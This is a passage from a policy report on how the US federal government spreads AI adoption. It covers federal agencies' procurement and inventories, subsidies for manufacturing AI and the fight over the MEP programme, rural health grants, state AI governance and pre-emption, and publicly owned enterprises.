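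1. Officials define the need. They have to turn a wish for faster planning into requirements that a supplier can meet and the agency can test. At all five agencies that GAO studied, officials said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers.
2. They find the money. The budget process starts about a year and a half before the fiscal year does, so officials must predict the cost of a technology that may change several times before they can buy it.
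3. They choose a contract. FEMA got stuck here, because a new contract written for its specific needs would have taken too long to meet key deadlines. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, with up to a year for approval alone. FEMA ordered the tool through an existing contract instead.
4. They agree terms. The existing contract was faster but limited the AI terms that FEMA could add. Its staff could not require the supplier to carry out further tests to improve the planning features.
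5. They get permission to run the system. An official authorises it after a security assessment at a single point in time, and a major change typically means another assessment. This suits software that changes rarely better than it suits AI.
6. Staff use the tool and check its work. By February 2026 FEMA had retired it. The auditors do not say why, so it would be wrong to blame the missing tests.

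The contracts in GAO's sample predate M-25-22, so FEMA's experience shows the problems the memorandum addresses but not whether it solves them. It also shows a risk of relying on shared contracts, which save time at the third step but may cause problems at the fourth for an agency with unusual needs. GSA can reduce this risk by negotiating good AI terms in advance, and it says that for USAi it reused terms that had worked in earlier purchases.

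Delays also affect who can sell to the government. According to the Wilson Center, a new supplier may spend twice as long pursuing its first federal contract as it has between funding rounds. Large contractors can wait more easily than small start-ups.

### The Pentagon's emphasis on speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats the speed at which new tools reach troops and staff as decisive. It calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. At the VA's two-year pace, a model would be obsolete before anyone could use it. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum of June 2026, likewise directed agencies to speed up their access to advanced models.

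The Pentagon can move faster partly because Congress lets it use "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from the standard purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. Agreements of this type attract companies that dislike government accounting and intellectual property rules, but GAO had found earlier that they can also make it harder to hold suppliers accountable.

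The Pentagon's Maven programme analyses satellite and aerial images to identify potential targets for people to assess. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible, but officials then found that they could not hold suppliers accountable for the weekly deliveries they needed. They have since added performance requirements, while still working in 90-day cycles and trying several suppliers on small contracts before making larger commitments. The programme kept much of its speed, which is some evidence for combining fast fielding with clear requirements.

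Refusing an expensive AI contract can also be worth the delay. The Army received proposals of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI targeting software in its new XM-30 infantry combat vehicles. The licences alone would have cost more than $500 million a year, so the Army rejected that price and is looking for a cheaper arrangement.

Defence dominates federal spending on AI. Dawson, Denford and Desouza, who also wrote the Brookings contract study, report in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) that the money agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value, the amount the government would pay if it used them in full, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Pentagon held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9% of the potential value, leaving about $1 billion in potential value for all other agencies combined.

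Agencies had committed only about 8% of the $91.8 billion, and they may never spend the rest. A contract shows only that an agency has agreed to buy something, not whether anyone uses the product or works better with it. The growth in contracts is therefore weaker support for the plan's innovation pillar than Dawson and colleagues suggest. Their finding that 87% of suppliers hold just one or two contracts fits their view that much of the government is still experimenting.

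Less is public about AI use at the Pentagon, the biggest federal spender on AI, than at other agencies. The Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI systems, and GAO chose its military cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

### What an inventory counts

Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI "use cases", which are particular applications such as sorting veterans' claims or detecting intruders in a computer network. Brookings counted 710 in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, across 41 agencies. The 2025 total was 69% higher than the 2024 total. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the increase, though Brookings thinks use has grown as well.

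Most of the growth in AI use cases came from large agencies, whose share of the total rose from 69% to 76% in a year. Five large agencies have accounted for more than half the total in each of the past three years.

| Agency size | Average use cases in 2024 | Average use cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 employees) | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 4 | 5 |

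These averages do not prove that large agencies use AI more intensively. An agency with 500 employees and five use cases has ten use cases per thousand employees, while one with 100,000 employees and 211 use cases has about two. Large agencies also do more kinds of work. But small agencies have fewer people to spare for trials, and the 11 that took part in 2025 reported only 60 use cases in total.

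Nearly 60% of the entries with information on their stage were pilots or had not reached deployment. Some of the rest are important to the public. At the Social Security Administration, 17 use cases, or about half its inventory, support benefits and other services. At the VA, 166 concern health and medical services.

The inventory's basic weakness is that it counts every use case equally. A chatbot that 50,000 employees open each morning counts as one, and so does a program that a single analyst runs twice a year. The count does not show how many people use a system or how often, how accurate it is, or whether the agency has changed its work to benefit from it. An agency could double its use cases and still take just as long to process a claim.

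Agencies also count AI uses differently. Some listed R and Stata, which are ordinary statistics tools, while others left them out. Some listed one product several times for different offices, with a different risk level each time. The inventories leave out national security and the work of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team the administration set up in 2025. Because agencies identify use cases inconsistently, it is hard to follow a project from one year to the next, and a reader often cannot tell whether last year's pilot succeeded. The inventories are useful for finding out where agencies are trying AI, but they are a poor measure of how widely AI has spread and a worse one of whether government has improved.

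### Staff and lessons

Ding's theory stresses skills, and by that standard the government's hiring record looks worrying. Federal agencies have posted more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and Brookings found that fewer than 3% mentioned AI skills. In 2024, during a hiring drive under Biden, 318 postings mentioned them. From the start of 2025 to Brookings' study in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

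The second Trump administration cut the federal workforce just after many AI specialists had arrived. Recent hires are easier to dismiss because they are still on probation, though nobody has published a count of the specialists who left. The administration has since created the U.S. Tech Force, which hires people for two years. Temporary experts can start projects quickly, but agencies also need staff who stay long enough to deal with later failures. Brookings suggests that linking AI to job cuts may have made the remaining staff more reluctant to adopt it.

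Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of skill, since agencies can train their own employees or hire contractors. Contractors worked on 72% of the deployed use cases for which agencies reported who developed them. For projects not yet deployed, the split between contractors and in-house teams was roughly even. Agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, or they may be able to build prototypes but need outside help to deploy them. An agency that relies on contractors still needs staff who can judge the contractors' work. Officials on one VA project told GAO that they struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise.

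Agencies could make up for some of this by learning from one another. M-25-22 calls for them to share lessons through an online collection run by GSA. But GAO found that four of the largest buyers or coordinators of AI (the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the VA and GSA itself) were not systematically recording lessons, and their policies did not require them to. Officials at all the agencies in the study said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI.

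The VA tested SoKat, a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials dropped it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. They kept no record of the lessons, although the VA had several other AI projects aimed at preventing suicide. FEMA staff found that a damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but they also did not document this for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

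GAO's 13 cases do not represent the whole government, and it reviewed policies in effect in September 2025, three months before agencies had to align them with M-25-22. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendations, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. That month, GSA invited employees from across the government to see its successful technology projects, according to *GSA wants other agencies to borrow what's working on tech* (Konkel, 2026). Such events may help agencies copy a success, but a team planning another suicide-prevention tool would also need to know why the VA gave up on SoKat.

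## How does it push AI into manufacturing?

The government can order its own agencies to adopt AI, but it has to persuade manufacturers, which it does through research centres, advisers, grants and tax breaks. The sums are small, and since April 2025 the administration has repeatedly tried to end the largest of the grant programmes, a network of advisers for small manufacturers.

### What AI does in a factory

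Factories use AI for several kinds of work:

- Inspection: a camera photographs each bottle on a line, and a model rejects the cracked ones.
- Predictive maintenance: a model learns which vibrations come before a bearing fails, so the crew can replace it before the line stops.
- Scheduling: software chooses the order of jobs so that machines spend less time idle.
- Design: a model proposes a lighter bracket that carries the same load.
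- Robot control: a robot arm picks up parts lying at odd angles, where an ordinary robot needs every part in the same position.

Predictive maintenance shows why bringing AI into a factory is harder than installing an app. The plant needs sensors on its motors and records of past breakdowns with the right dates and causes, but many mechanics will have written only "fixed pump". Someone must connect the model to the software that orders spare parts and schedules repairs. The mechanics then have to learn when to act on the model's warnings and stop a machine that still sounds fine.

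Much of this work has to be repeated at each plant, so CSIS doubts that the subscription model that spread earlier software will suit industrial AI. AI is especially hard to use in job shops, which make small batches to order, because their products change too often for a model to learn much from any one of them.

Digital records help plants adopt AI but are not enough. In 2021, 91% of American plants stored at least some information digitally, but only 22.8% used any AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use was correlated with cloud computing and predictive statistics, but not with older on-site computers.

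The same Census survey asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 43% named cost, 28% saw no use for it, 12% lacked expertise and 9% mentioned employees' attitudes. Only 1% named uncertainty about regulation or industry standards. The AI Action Plan emphasizes removing rules that slow adoption, which looks like the wrong priority for factories. The survey is five years old and more managers may name regulation now, but the share would have to be far higher to rival cost.

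### The productivity J-curve

Economists call the dip and later recovery that can follow adoption a *productivity J-curve*, after its shape on a graph. Suppose a gearbox plant normally adds $10 million a year to the value of its materials. With invented figures, adopting AI might look like this:

| Year | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0m | $9.2m | −$0.8m | −$0.8m |
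| 2 | $10.0m | $9.7m | −$0.3m | −$1.1m |
| 3 | $10.0m | $10.3m | +$0.3m | −$0.8m |
| 4 | $10.0m | $10.5m | +$0.5m | −$0.3m |
| 5 | $10.0m | $10.6m | +$0.6m | +$0.3m |

A researcher who visited in year 1 would conclude that AI cuts productivity by 8%, and one who visited in year 4 that it raises it by 5%. The plant does not make up its losses until year 5. If its owner could afford to lose only $1 million, the project would end in year 2.

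The best evidence for this pattern in American factories is the Census study by McElheran and colleagues. It uses two sets of data. One covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, weighted to represent roughly 300,000. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracks the growth of the survivors to 2021. The study measures how heavily each business used AI and estimates what happened to productivity when use was one standard deviation higher, which is a substantial step up compared with other businesses:

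| Comparison | Estimated change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 that were similar in size, industry, management and equipment | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on whether they had AI skills | About −44% |

A simple comparison of plants with and without AI could understate the harm, because better-run plants may be more likely to adopt it. McElheran and colleagues therefore based the 44% estimate on whether the manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, which affects AI use but should not affect productivity in any other way. The estimate applies only to plants on the margin, about 3% of the sample, that adopted AI because they did not see this obstacle. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitised. The estimated loss of profit was about $11 million, as much as an average plant in the sample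 earns in a year.

This method could be flawed because a manager who has never thought about AI will not report lacking AI skills, and may run a less productive plant for other reasons. McElheran and colleagues checked job shops and single-plant firms, where the answer about skills did not predict AI use, and found that it did not predict productivity there either. That is reassuring, but the smaller estimates are still a better guide than 44% to what a typical plant should expect. All three estimates agree in direction.

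The losses seem to come from real disruption. Heavier AI use led plants to buy more robots and employ fewer workers in the short run. Plants at least 25 years old had the largest losses. They cut back on reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, and fewer of their workers knew the production targets. Firms trying to enter new markets or launch new products lost less, while those focused on cutting costs had no clear advantage. Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow also seemed to do better.

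The later gains were smaller. Among firms that survived to 2021, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment over four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. Younger businesses gained more, with labour productivity growing roughly 2% faster. On these numbers, the average adopter had not clearly made up its initial loss by 2021. McElheran and colleagues say they cannot identify when the net return becomes positive, and that their estimates of later growth are probably somewhat too high. Today's models might shorten the dip by doing some of the integration work.

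### How many factories use AI?

Manufacturing lags behind office-based industries in adopting AI. *AI innovation*, a 2026 paper by deBlanc-Knowles and Pan for the Atlantic Council think tank, cites recent Census figures showing AI adoption rates of 38% in the information sector, 13% in manufacturing and 8% in transportation.

It looks odd that 22.8% of plants used AI in 2021 and only 13% of manufacturers in 2026. Use has almost certainly not fallen. The two surveys count different things:

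- The 2021 survey asked about AI in six business functions, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and then about particular technologies, such as machine vision. A manager who would answer "no" to a general question may remember, when asked about maintenance, that the maintenance software uses AI.
- It counted plants, while the Census Bureau's regular survey counts businesses. Large companies use AI more and own many plants, so counting plants gives a higher figure.
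- Surveys draw the line around AI differently. Nearly 65% of plants used predictive analytics, such as a statistical forecast of next month's orders. The 2021 survey defined this separately, but a vaguer question might count some of it as AI.

Estimates of AI use depend on the definition, even within a single survey. When McElheran and colleagues counted only the particular technologies in the 2021 survey, the share of plants using AI was 12.6%, compared with 22.8% under a broader definition. The share of production that relied on AI was 2.3% by the narrow definition and 8% by the broad one.

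National productivity statistics can't yet show whether AI is helping factories. Suppose the 13% of manufacturers that use AI produce 13% of the sector's output, and each becomes 5% more productive. The sector's productivity would rise by only about 0.65%, and a recession or a change in what factories make can easily move it by more than that in a year. Adopters still in the dip would pull the figure down. Figures for the whole economy are also hard to interpret, because building a data centre adds to national output even if no factory makes good use of it. CSIS says investment in data centres has driven much, and perhaps nearly all, of recent growth.

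### What the government pays for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main manufacturing programmes. In December 2025 NIST announced two centres to develop AI tools and help companies adopt them, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that manages research centres for the government, operates both. They share $20 million from NIST's existing resources. The manufacturing centre works on AI agents for factories, and NIST has since made this work part of the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science.

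NIST also plans an institute on AI and resilient manufacturing, with up to $70 million of its own money over five years and at least as much from other sources. It suggested that applicants might work on predictive maintenance, supply chains or faster approval of new production processes. The competition opened in 2024, and NIST was due to choose a winner around 1 March 2025, according to *FY2024 Manufacturing USA Institute*, a federal funding notice. In June 2026, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) still described the institute as "expected". By then it was more than a year late, and the models applicants had in mind when writing their proposals were long out of date.

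Some research money under the CHIPS Act can also go to AI. NIST amended its call for proposals to include AI-enabled design and manufacturing, automation, and digital twins (computer simulations of real machines or plants). The Wilson Center classifies this as an intermediate step and doesn't say how much of the money is for AI.

| Programme | Federal money in 2026 | Administration's request for 2027 |
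|---|---|---|
| Advisers for small manufacturers | $175m | $0 |
| Manufacturing USA institutes | $37m | $37m |
| NIST research on advanced manufacturing | $43.4m | $35.9m |
| NIST research and standards for AI | $56m | $73m |

These figures come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Most of the proposed increase for AI would go to CAISI, the office that tests AI models. Its budget would rise from $11 million to $28 million. In this part of the budget, the administration wants to spend more on examining advanced AI and far less on helping small factories use new technology. But CAISI's job is partly commercial, and Gates and Szakal list "global adoption of American AI" among the reasons for the increase.

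Private spending is far larger. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the advisers' annual budget in about five hours. The comparison is a little unfair because advice costs less than data centres, but the advisers' budget is still only about $580 per American plant.

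Tax rules probably reach more factories than the grants do. The tax law of July 2025 lets a business deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year it starts using it. A firm that buys a $200,000 robot and pays the 21% corporate rate can cut that year's tax bill by $42,000, instead of spreading the saving over several years. This helps with cost, the obstacle managers name most often. But the rule gives the same deduction for a machine with no AI in it, and it doesn't make up for lost output. It also helps least when profits are low, as they are likely to be during the dip of a J-curve.

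Support for robots mostly overlaps with these general measures. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan want the government to do more through partnerships in which companies give researchers access to expensive robots and the government pays for the research.

### The attempts to end the advice network

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) is a network of centres that help small and medium-sized manufacturers cut costs, train workers and adopt technology. It has nearly 1,400 advisers at more than 450 locations, or roughly one adviser for every 200 American plants. NIST lists AI and robotics among the technologies the centres should help spread. The MEP is the closest thing the government has to Ding's "skill infrastructure" for factories.

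The administration and Congress have been fighting over it since early 2025:

- In April 2025 NIST told ten centres that it would not renew their contracts, according to Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication. After lawmakers and manufacturers protested, it restored the money but guaranteed it for only six months.
- In October NIST's acting director wrote that the agency would end the programme because it was "not consistent with the Secretary's priorities". IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation* reported the letter.
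- Congress nevertheless provided $175 million for 2026 and forbade the agency to reduce the number of centres, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026), a summary of a bill to protect the programme.
- In April 2026 the White House asked for no money for 2027 and called the programme ["underperforming and unnecessary"]. The House version of the budget restored the full $175 million.

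The fight has disrupted the service. California has more than 35,000 manufacturers, but in June 2026 members of Congress were still asking Commerce by letter when it would re-establish a centre there (Office of Representative Torres, 2026). In July, 13 centres were waiting for their contracts, according to *13 Manufacturing Extension Partnerships in Funding Limbo* (Putre, 2026). That month NIST invited bids to run centres in 14 places, offering about $46 million, a third of it for California. In September it awarded more than $30 million to centres in 11 states and Puerto Rico (NIST, 2026).

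NIST has also started a pilot to link the centres with its laboratories and the Manufacturing USA institutes, Manufacturing Dive reported in June. The link is sensible, since an institute can develop a tool but has few people to install it in small factories. It is strange, though, to build it while the White House is asking Congress to close one of the programmes it would connect.

### Do the programmes speed up adoption?

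*Trump Administration Moves to Gut Program That Helps Small Manufacturers* reports that senators who support the MEP cited a study by Summit Consulting and the Upjohn Institute. The study found a financial return of more than 17 to 1, or about $3 billion, on the $175 million the government spent in 2023. Industrial Distribution's *President's 2027 Budget to Kill Manufacturing Extension Partnership* credits the network with helping companies achieve $15 billion in results in 2024.

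Such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the manufacturers would have done without help. A manufacturer that calls an adviser may already be planning to expand, and might have grown anyway. The return is some evidence against the White House's claim that the programme underperforms. But it covers everything the centres do, from finding suppliers to training welders, so it doesn't show that the programme spreads AI.

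Researchers could use the funding fight as a possibly better test, by comparing AI use among small manufacturers in the states where ten centres lost funding in April 2025 with use elsewhere. Those centres seem to have lost it because of when their contracts ended, not because they performed badly. The funding probably returned too soon for much difference to appear, so California's longer gap may be more informative.

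There is a reasonable case for public help even without such a test. A factory's neighbours can learn from how it uses AI, but the factory bears all the losses from its own mistakes. CSIS therefore expects firms to adopt AI too slowly if left to the market, and proposes "AI Adoption Accelerators" at colleges, which would train young people and send them to local firms to install AI. In return, the government would pay more of the participating colleges' research overheads. Only 12% of plant managers named a lack of expertise as an obstacle, so the trainees might do more good by finding uses for AI in the 28% of plants whose managers saw no use for it.

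Advisers and trainees would not cover the cost of the temporary drop in a factory's productivity. Low-interest loans, which deBlanc-Knowles and Pan suggest for sectors such as health care and transportation, might suit factories better. The firm would get the money while its output was down and repay it once productivity recovered. The government would have to accept losses on plants that never recovered, and the Census study suggests that old plants would be the riskiest borrowers.

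## How does AI reach state governments, public enterprises and infrastructure?

The White House can tell federal agencies to adopt AI, but it cannot tell states to do so. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1990s that Congress may not order states to carry out federal programmes, a principle known as anti-commandeering. States issue driving licences, pay unemployment benefits and run Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Much of the government that Americans deal with in person is therefore outside the budget office's AI rules, and the federal government has to persuade states to adopt AI through money, shared contracts, guidance and lighter regulation.

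### Paying states to modernise

The $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program is a good example of what grants can do. The 2025 law that created it will probably reduce Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over a decade, and Congress meant the program to soften the effect on rural areas. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the program, which pays states $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030.

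CMS's *Transforming Rural Healthcare in America* lists ten permitted uses of the funding, and each state must choose at least three. One is training and technical help for rural hospitals that adopt new technology, including AI, robotics and remote monitoring. Other permitted uses, such as new software, could also include AI. But a state could receive its full share of the funding without spending any of it on AI.

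CMS splits half the money equally among the states, so each gets $100 million a year. It divides the other half based on each state's rural need, its policies and how promising its plans are. First-year awards ranged from $147 million for New Jersey to $281 million for Texas, according to CMS (2025).

The half of the money that CMS divides gives federal officials some influence over state law. *Trump Dangles Rural Health Dollars To Push States To Change Hospital Laws* (Jones, 2026) reports that the administration linked part of the money to promises such as ending certificate-of-need laws, which restrict the building of new hospitals. Officials also control where and how states spend their awards and can threaten to take money back, according to *Backed by Threat of Clawbacks, Feds Wield Tight Grip* (Tribble and Zionts, 2026). A future grant could reward states for adopting AI in the same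 way.

Many states have chosen AI without such a condition. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care". Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, found that many state health leaders share his enthusiasm. The most common plans are for paperwork, such as medical notes, billing codes and insurers' approvals. Others affect patients directly. Mississippi wants AI to help emergency medics decide where to take patients and how to treat them, and Utah is interested in AI that handles prescription refill requests.

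The evidence for these uses is thin. One academic review found only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural health care between 2010 and April 2025, few of which measured outcomes, according to KFF Health News' *Rural Health Payout* series. Researchers usually test medical AI at large academic hospitals, on patients who may have different illnesses from rural patients and live closer to a doctor. At a clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, staff surveys before and after the clinic introduced AI note-taking suggested that it reduced burnout. But Phillip Mues, who oversees the clinic's technology, doubts that AI can save enough money to keep a rural hospital from closing.

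The programme will probably produce better data on AI adoption than on health. CMS has no reporting requirements specific to AI, and many states' applications mention tracking only how much people use it. Vermont asks organisations that receive money for AI note-taking tools how many clinicians and patients the tools serve, but not how much time they save. Connecticut will track how often AI-powered monitors give accurate alerts, which is much more useful. States do not have to publish their progress reports (Zionts, 2026, *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups Say*), so a state may not learn that a tool has already failed in another state.

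The programme gave states just over seven weeks to write their first applications. *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America’s Health* (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, 2026) reports that CMS then missed its 31 October 2026 deadline for announcing the second year's awards. A hospital that does not know next year's budget will find it hard to commit to software and staff that it needs for several years.

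### Shared contracts, guidance and permits

Shared purchasing is a less effective way to spread AI to state and local governments. A 2002 law lets them buy information technology through some of GSA's contracts, which can spare a small state a long negotiation. But GSA made its OneGov agreements for federal agencies, and states have their own alternative, NASPO ValuePoint, in which one state leads a contract negotiation and others join the contract.

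Guidance costs far less than grants and may have done more to shape how states manage AI. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary advice on handling problems such as inaccuracy, privacy breaches and bias. About three-quarters of the state AI officers in a recent survey said they used it, more than any other framework, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026).

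The government can also make its own rules easier to satisfy through FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates the permits a large project needs from different agencies. The first data-centre project to join was an expansion in Richmond, Virginia, and a technology campus in Ohio followed. Even if FAST-41 speeds up approval of data centres, it will not help Virginia's own agencies use AI.

### What states have done with AI

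StateScoop describes a survey, released in November 2026, in which the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) questioned AI officers in 33 states and territories. NASCIO represents the heads of state technology offices.

| What state AI officers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their state has AI policies or guidance | 97% |
| Agencies can submit proposed AI uses for review | 83% |
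| They have jurisdiction over all executive agencies | 72% |
| They can set statewide AI policy on their own | 44% |
| Their state has no dedicated AI budget | 56% |
| Insufficient staff is one of their biggest challenges | 75% |

States have written rules faster than they have found the money or people to carry them out. The table may overstate their progress, because a state with nobody in charge of AI could hardly take part in the survey. The job is also new. Fewer than 20% of states had a chief AI officer or similar in 2023, while 25 states now have someone with AI in their title. Of those surveyed, 76% were the first to hold their post as currently defined.

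In NASCIO's 2025 survey, 82% of state technology chiefs said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Smart Cities Dive. A chief could truthfully have said yes if only one office used it, so the figure doesn't show what share of employees did. In the same survey, 90% reported pilot projects, but only 25% had dedicated funding for AI.

Pennsylvania ran one of the best-known pilots. From January 2024 it gave ChatGPT to 175 employees in 14 agencies. According to the state's report, they saved an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it, or about a fifth of a working day. But the employees estimated the savings themselves, and people tend to be poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken. The figure also doesn't show what they did with the extra time or whether residents were served any faster.

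New Jersey reports results closer to what the public would notice. The state says that people claiming unemployment benefits responded 35% faster after its labour department used AI to rewrite emails to them, and that the number of successfully resolved calls about a property-tax relief programme rose by 50% after staff used AI to improve the phone menu. These are the state's own figures, and other changes may have contributed, but they do measure the service people received. Staff could also make these improvements without having the public use a chatbot.

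State and local governments more commonly train employees to use AI than measure its effects. In April 2026, after a pilot in eight agencies, New York extended its AI training to a state workforce of more than 100,000. San José, California, has trained over 1,000 employees to build their own AI tools, including one that checks whether emergency vehicles have their equipment before they leave. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) concludes that most states are still at an early stage of adopting AI, and that very few have made it part of their core operations with robust measurement.

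### The fight over state AI laws

Washington welcomes states as users of AI but opposes many of them as regulators. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from the bill that created the rural health programme. Having failed in Congress, the administration turned to powers it already had. In December the White House issued Executive Order 14365, which argues that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The order criticises a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination by name. It sets several things in motion:

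- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026.
- **Broadband money.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and to make states that have them ineligible for part of a $42.45 billion programme that brings fast internet to places without it.
- **Other grants.** Agencies must consider whether they can withhold discretionary grants from states with such laws. A state that already has one could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.
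- **Federal standards.** The Federal Communications Commission must consider a reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The broadband threat applies to "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Phillips Lytle's *Executive Order Issued to Restrict State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts the amount at $21 billion, or roughly $400 million per state.

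Parts of the order's legal basis look weak. Federal law can override state law, but Congress has not passed a general AI law that would do so. The task force therefore has to argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with an existing federal regulation or is unlawful in some other way. Courts also expect grant conditions to be clear, to have some connection to the grant's purpose and to be authorized by Congress. The order tries to establish that connection by directing Commerce to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* predicted that the affected states would challenge any enforcement in federal court. But the threat of losing grant money may deter state legislators from supporting AI bills even if no court ever rules on it.

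The order also calls for White House advisers to draft a national law that would not override state laws on child safety, most state rules for data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft law and do not restrict the task force or the grant conditions. In a framework published in March 2026, the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws but leave states their powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services.

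A state can regulate through what it buys. StateScoop reports that California has expanded its oversight of AI suppliers and is advancing plans for independent safety audits. If Congress stopped California from requiring audits of every AI company, the state could still ask for them from companies that wanted its business. A supplier might then find it simpler to audit its product once for all customers. Wyoming has much less buying power, so the exemption would protect large states' influence better than small states'.

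States want to keep both roles. NASCIO's requests to Congress for the coming year include preserving states' right to regulate AI (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*). The National Conference of State Legislatures called its response to federal pre-emption "Partnership, Not Preemption". One technology chief quoted in NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) wanted Congress to stay "broad" and offer general guidance on ethics, intellectual property and disclosure.

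A national standard could spare companies some duplicated work, but the states reasonably object that striking down their laws before one exists would leave some harms without any specific rule. The administration's claim that state laws hold back adoption needs better evidence. Hardly any factory managers in the 2021 Census survey named regulation as an obstacle, although most state AI laws came later.

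### Publicly owned enterprises

The United States has far fewer state-owned enterprises than China. The main federal ones are the Postal Service, the passenger railway Amtrak and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which generates electricity for about 10 million people in seven states. Cities, states and local districts own many more, including about 2,000 electric utilities and most large ports and transit systems.

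The Postal Service has one of the better-documented uses of AI. Servers at 195 sites analyse images from mail-processing machines, so staff can search for a missing package by its appearance. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said in 2021 that a search that used to take eight or ten people several days now took one or two people a couple of hours. Nvidia has a commercial interest in these figures, but the task is specific enough for the Postal Service to check them. The Postal Service adopted the system before ChatGPT existed and without a White House campaign to adopt AI.

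Amtrak has used an automated phone agent called Julie since 2001. It has also hired a company to photograph passing trains and look for faults. Less is publicly known about the Tennessee Valley Authority's own use of AI than about the AI companies it supplies with power.

The president nominates most of the people who govern these enterprises, subject to Senate confirmation, and has some power to replace them. In 2025 Trump dismissed several TVA directors, leaving the board without a quorum. A president who wanted TVA to use more AI could choose directors who agreed. But the enterprises are not ordinary agencies. By law, Amtrak is not a department or agency of the government, and Congress exempted the Postal Service from most general federal laws on contracts and budgets.

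Local enterprises are even harder to direct. The country has roughly 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny. To get all of them to use AI to find leaks, a federal official would have to persuade thousands of councils and boards, many of which would have no engineer to spare.

The government has also become a shareholder in private companies. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. The announced terms made it a passive owner with no board seat and did not require Intel or its customers to adopt AI. The government obtained stronger powers over U.S. Steel when a Japanese company bought the firm. Its "golden share" lets the president veto certain plant closures and any move of the headquarters, but these powers protect domestic production and are unrelated to AI. On the published terms,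 the government has used shareholding to secure supplies, including chips, rather than to spread AI.

### AI in infrastructure and infrastructure for AI

"AI infrastructure" can mean infrastructure that uses AI, such as a water system where a model spots leaks from changes in pressure, or infrastructure built to run AI, such as a data centre and the gas turbine that powers it. The AI Action Plan's infrastructure pillar is mostly about building the second kind.

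| | AI used in infrastructure | Infrastructure built for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecasting demand and finding faults | New plants and lines for data centres |
| Water | Detecting leaks | Cooling supplies for data centres |
| Transport | Inspecting track and timing traffic lights | Roads to construction sites |
| Permitting | Searching past environmental reviews | Faster approval of data centres |
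| Who has to change how they work | Utilities, transit agencies and permit offices | Mostly developers and power companies |

Public enterprises can support AI projects without having to use AI themselves. In November 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) approved 150 megawatts of power for a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, one of the largest AI projects in the country. A city-owned utility delivers the power.

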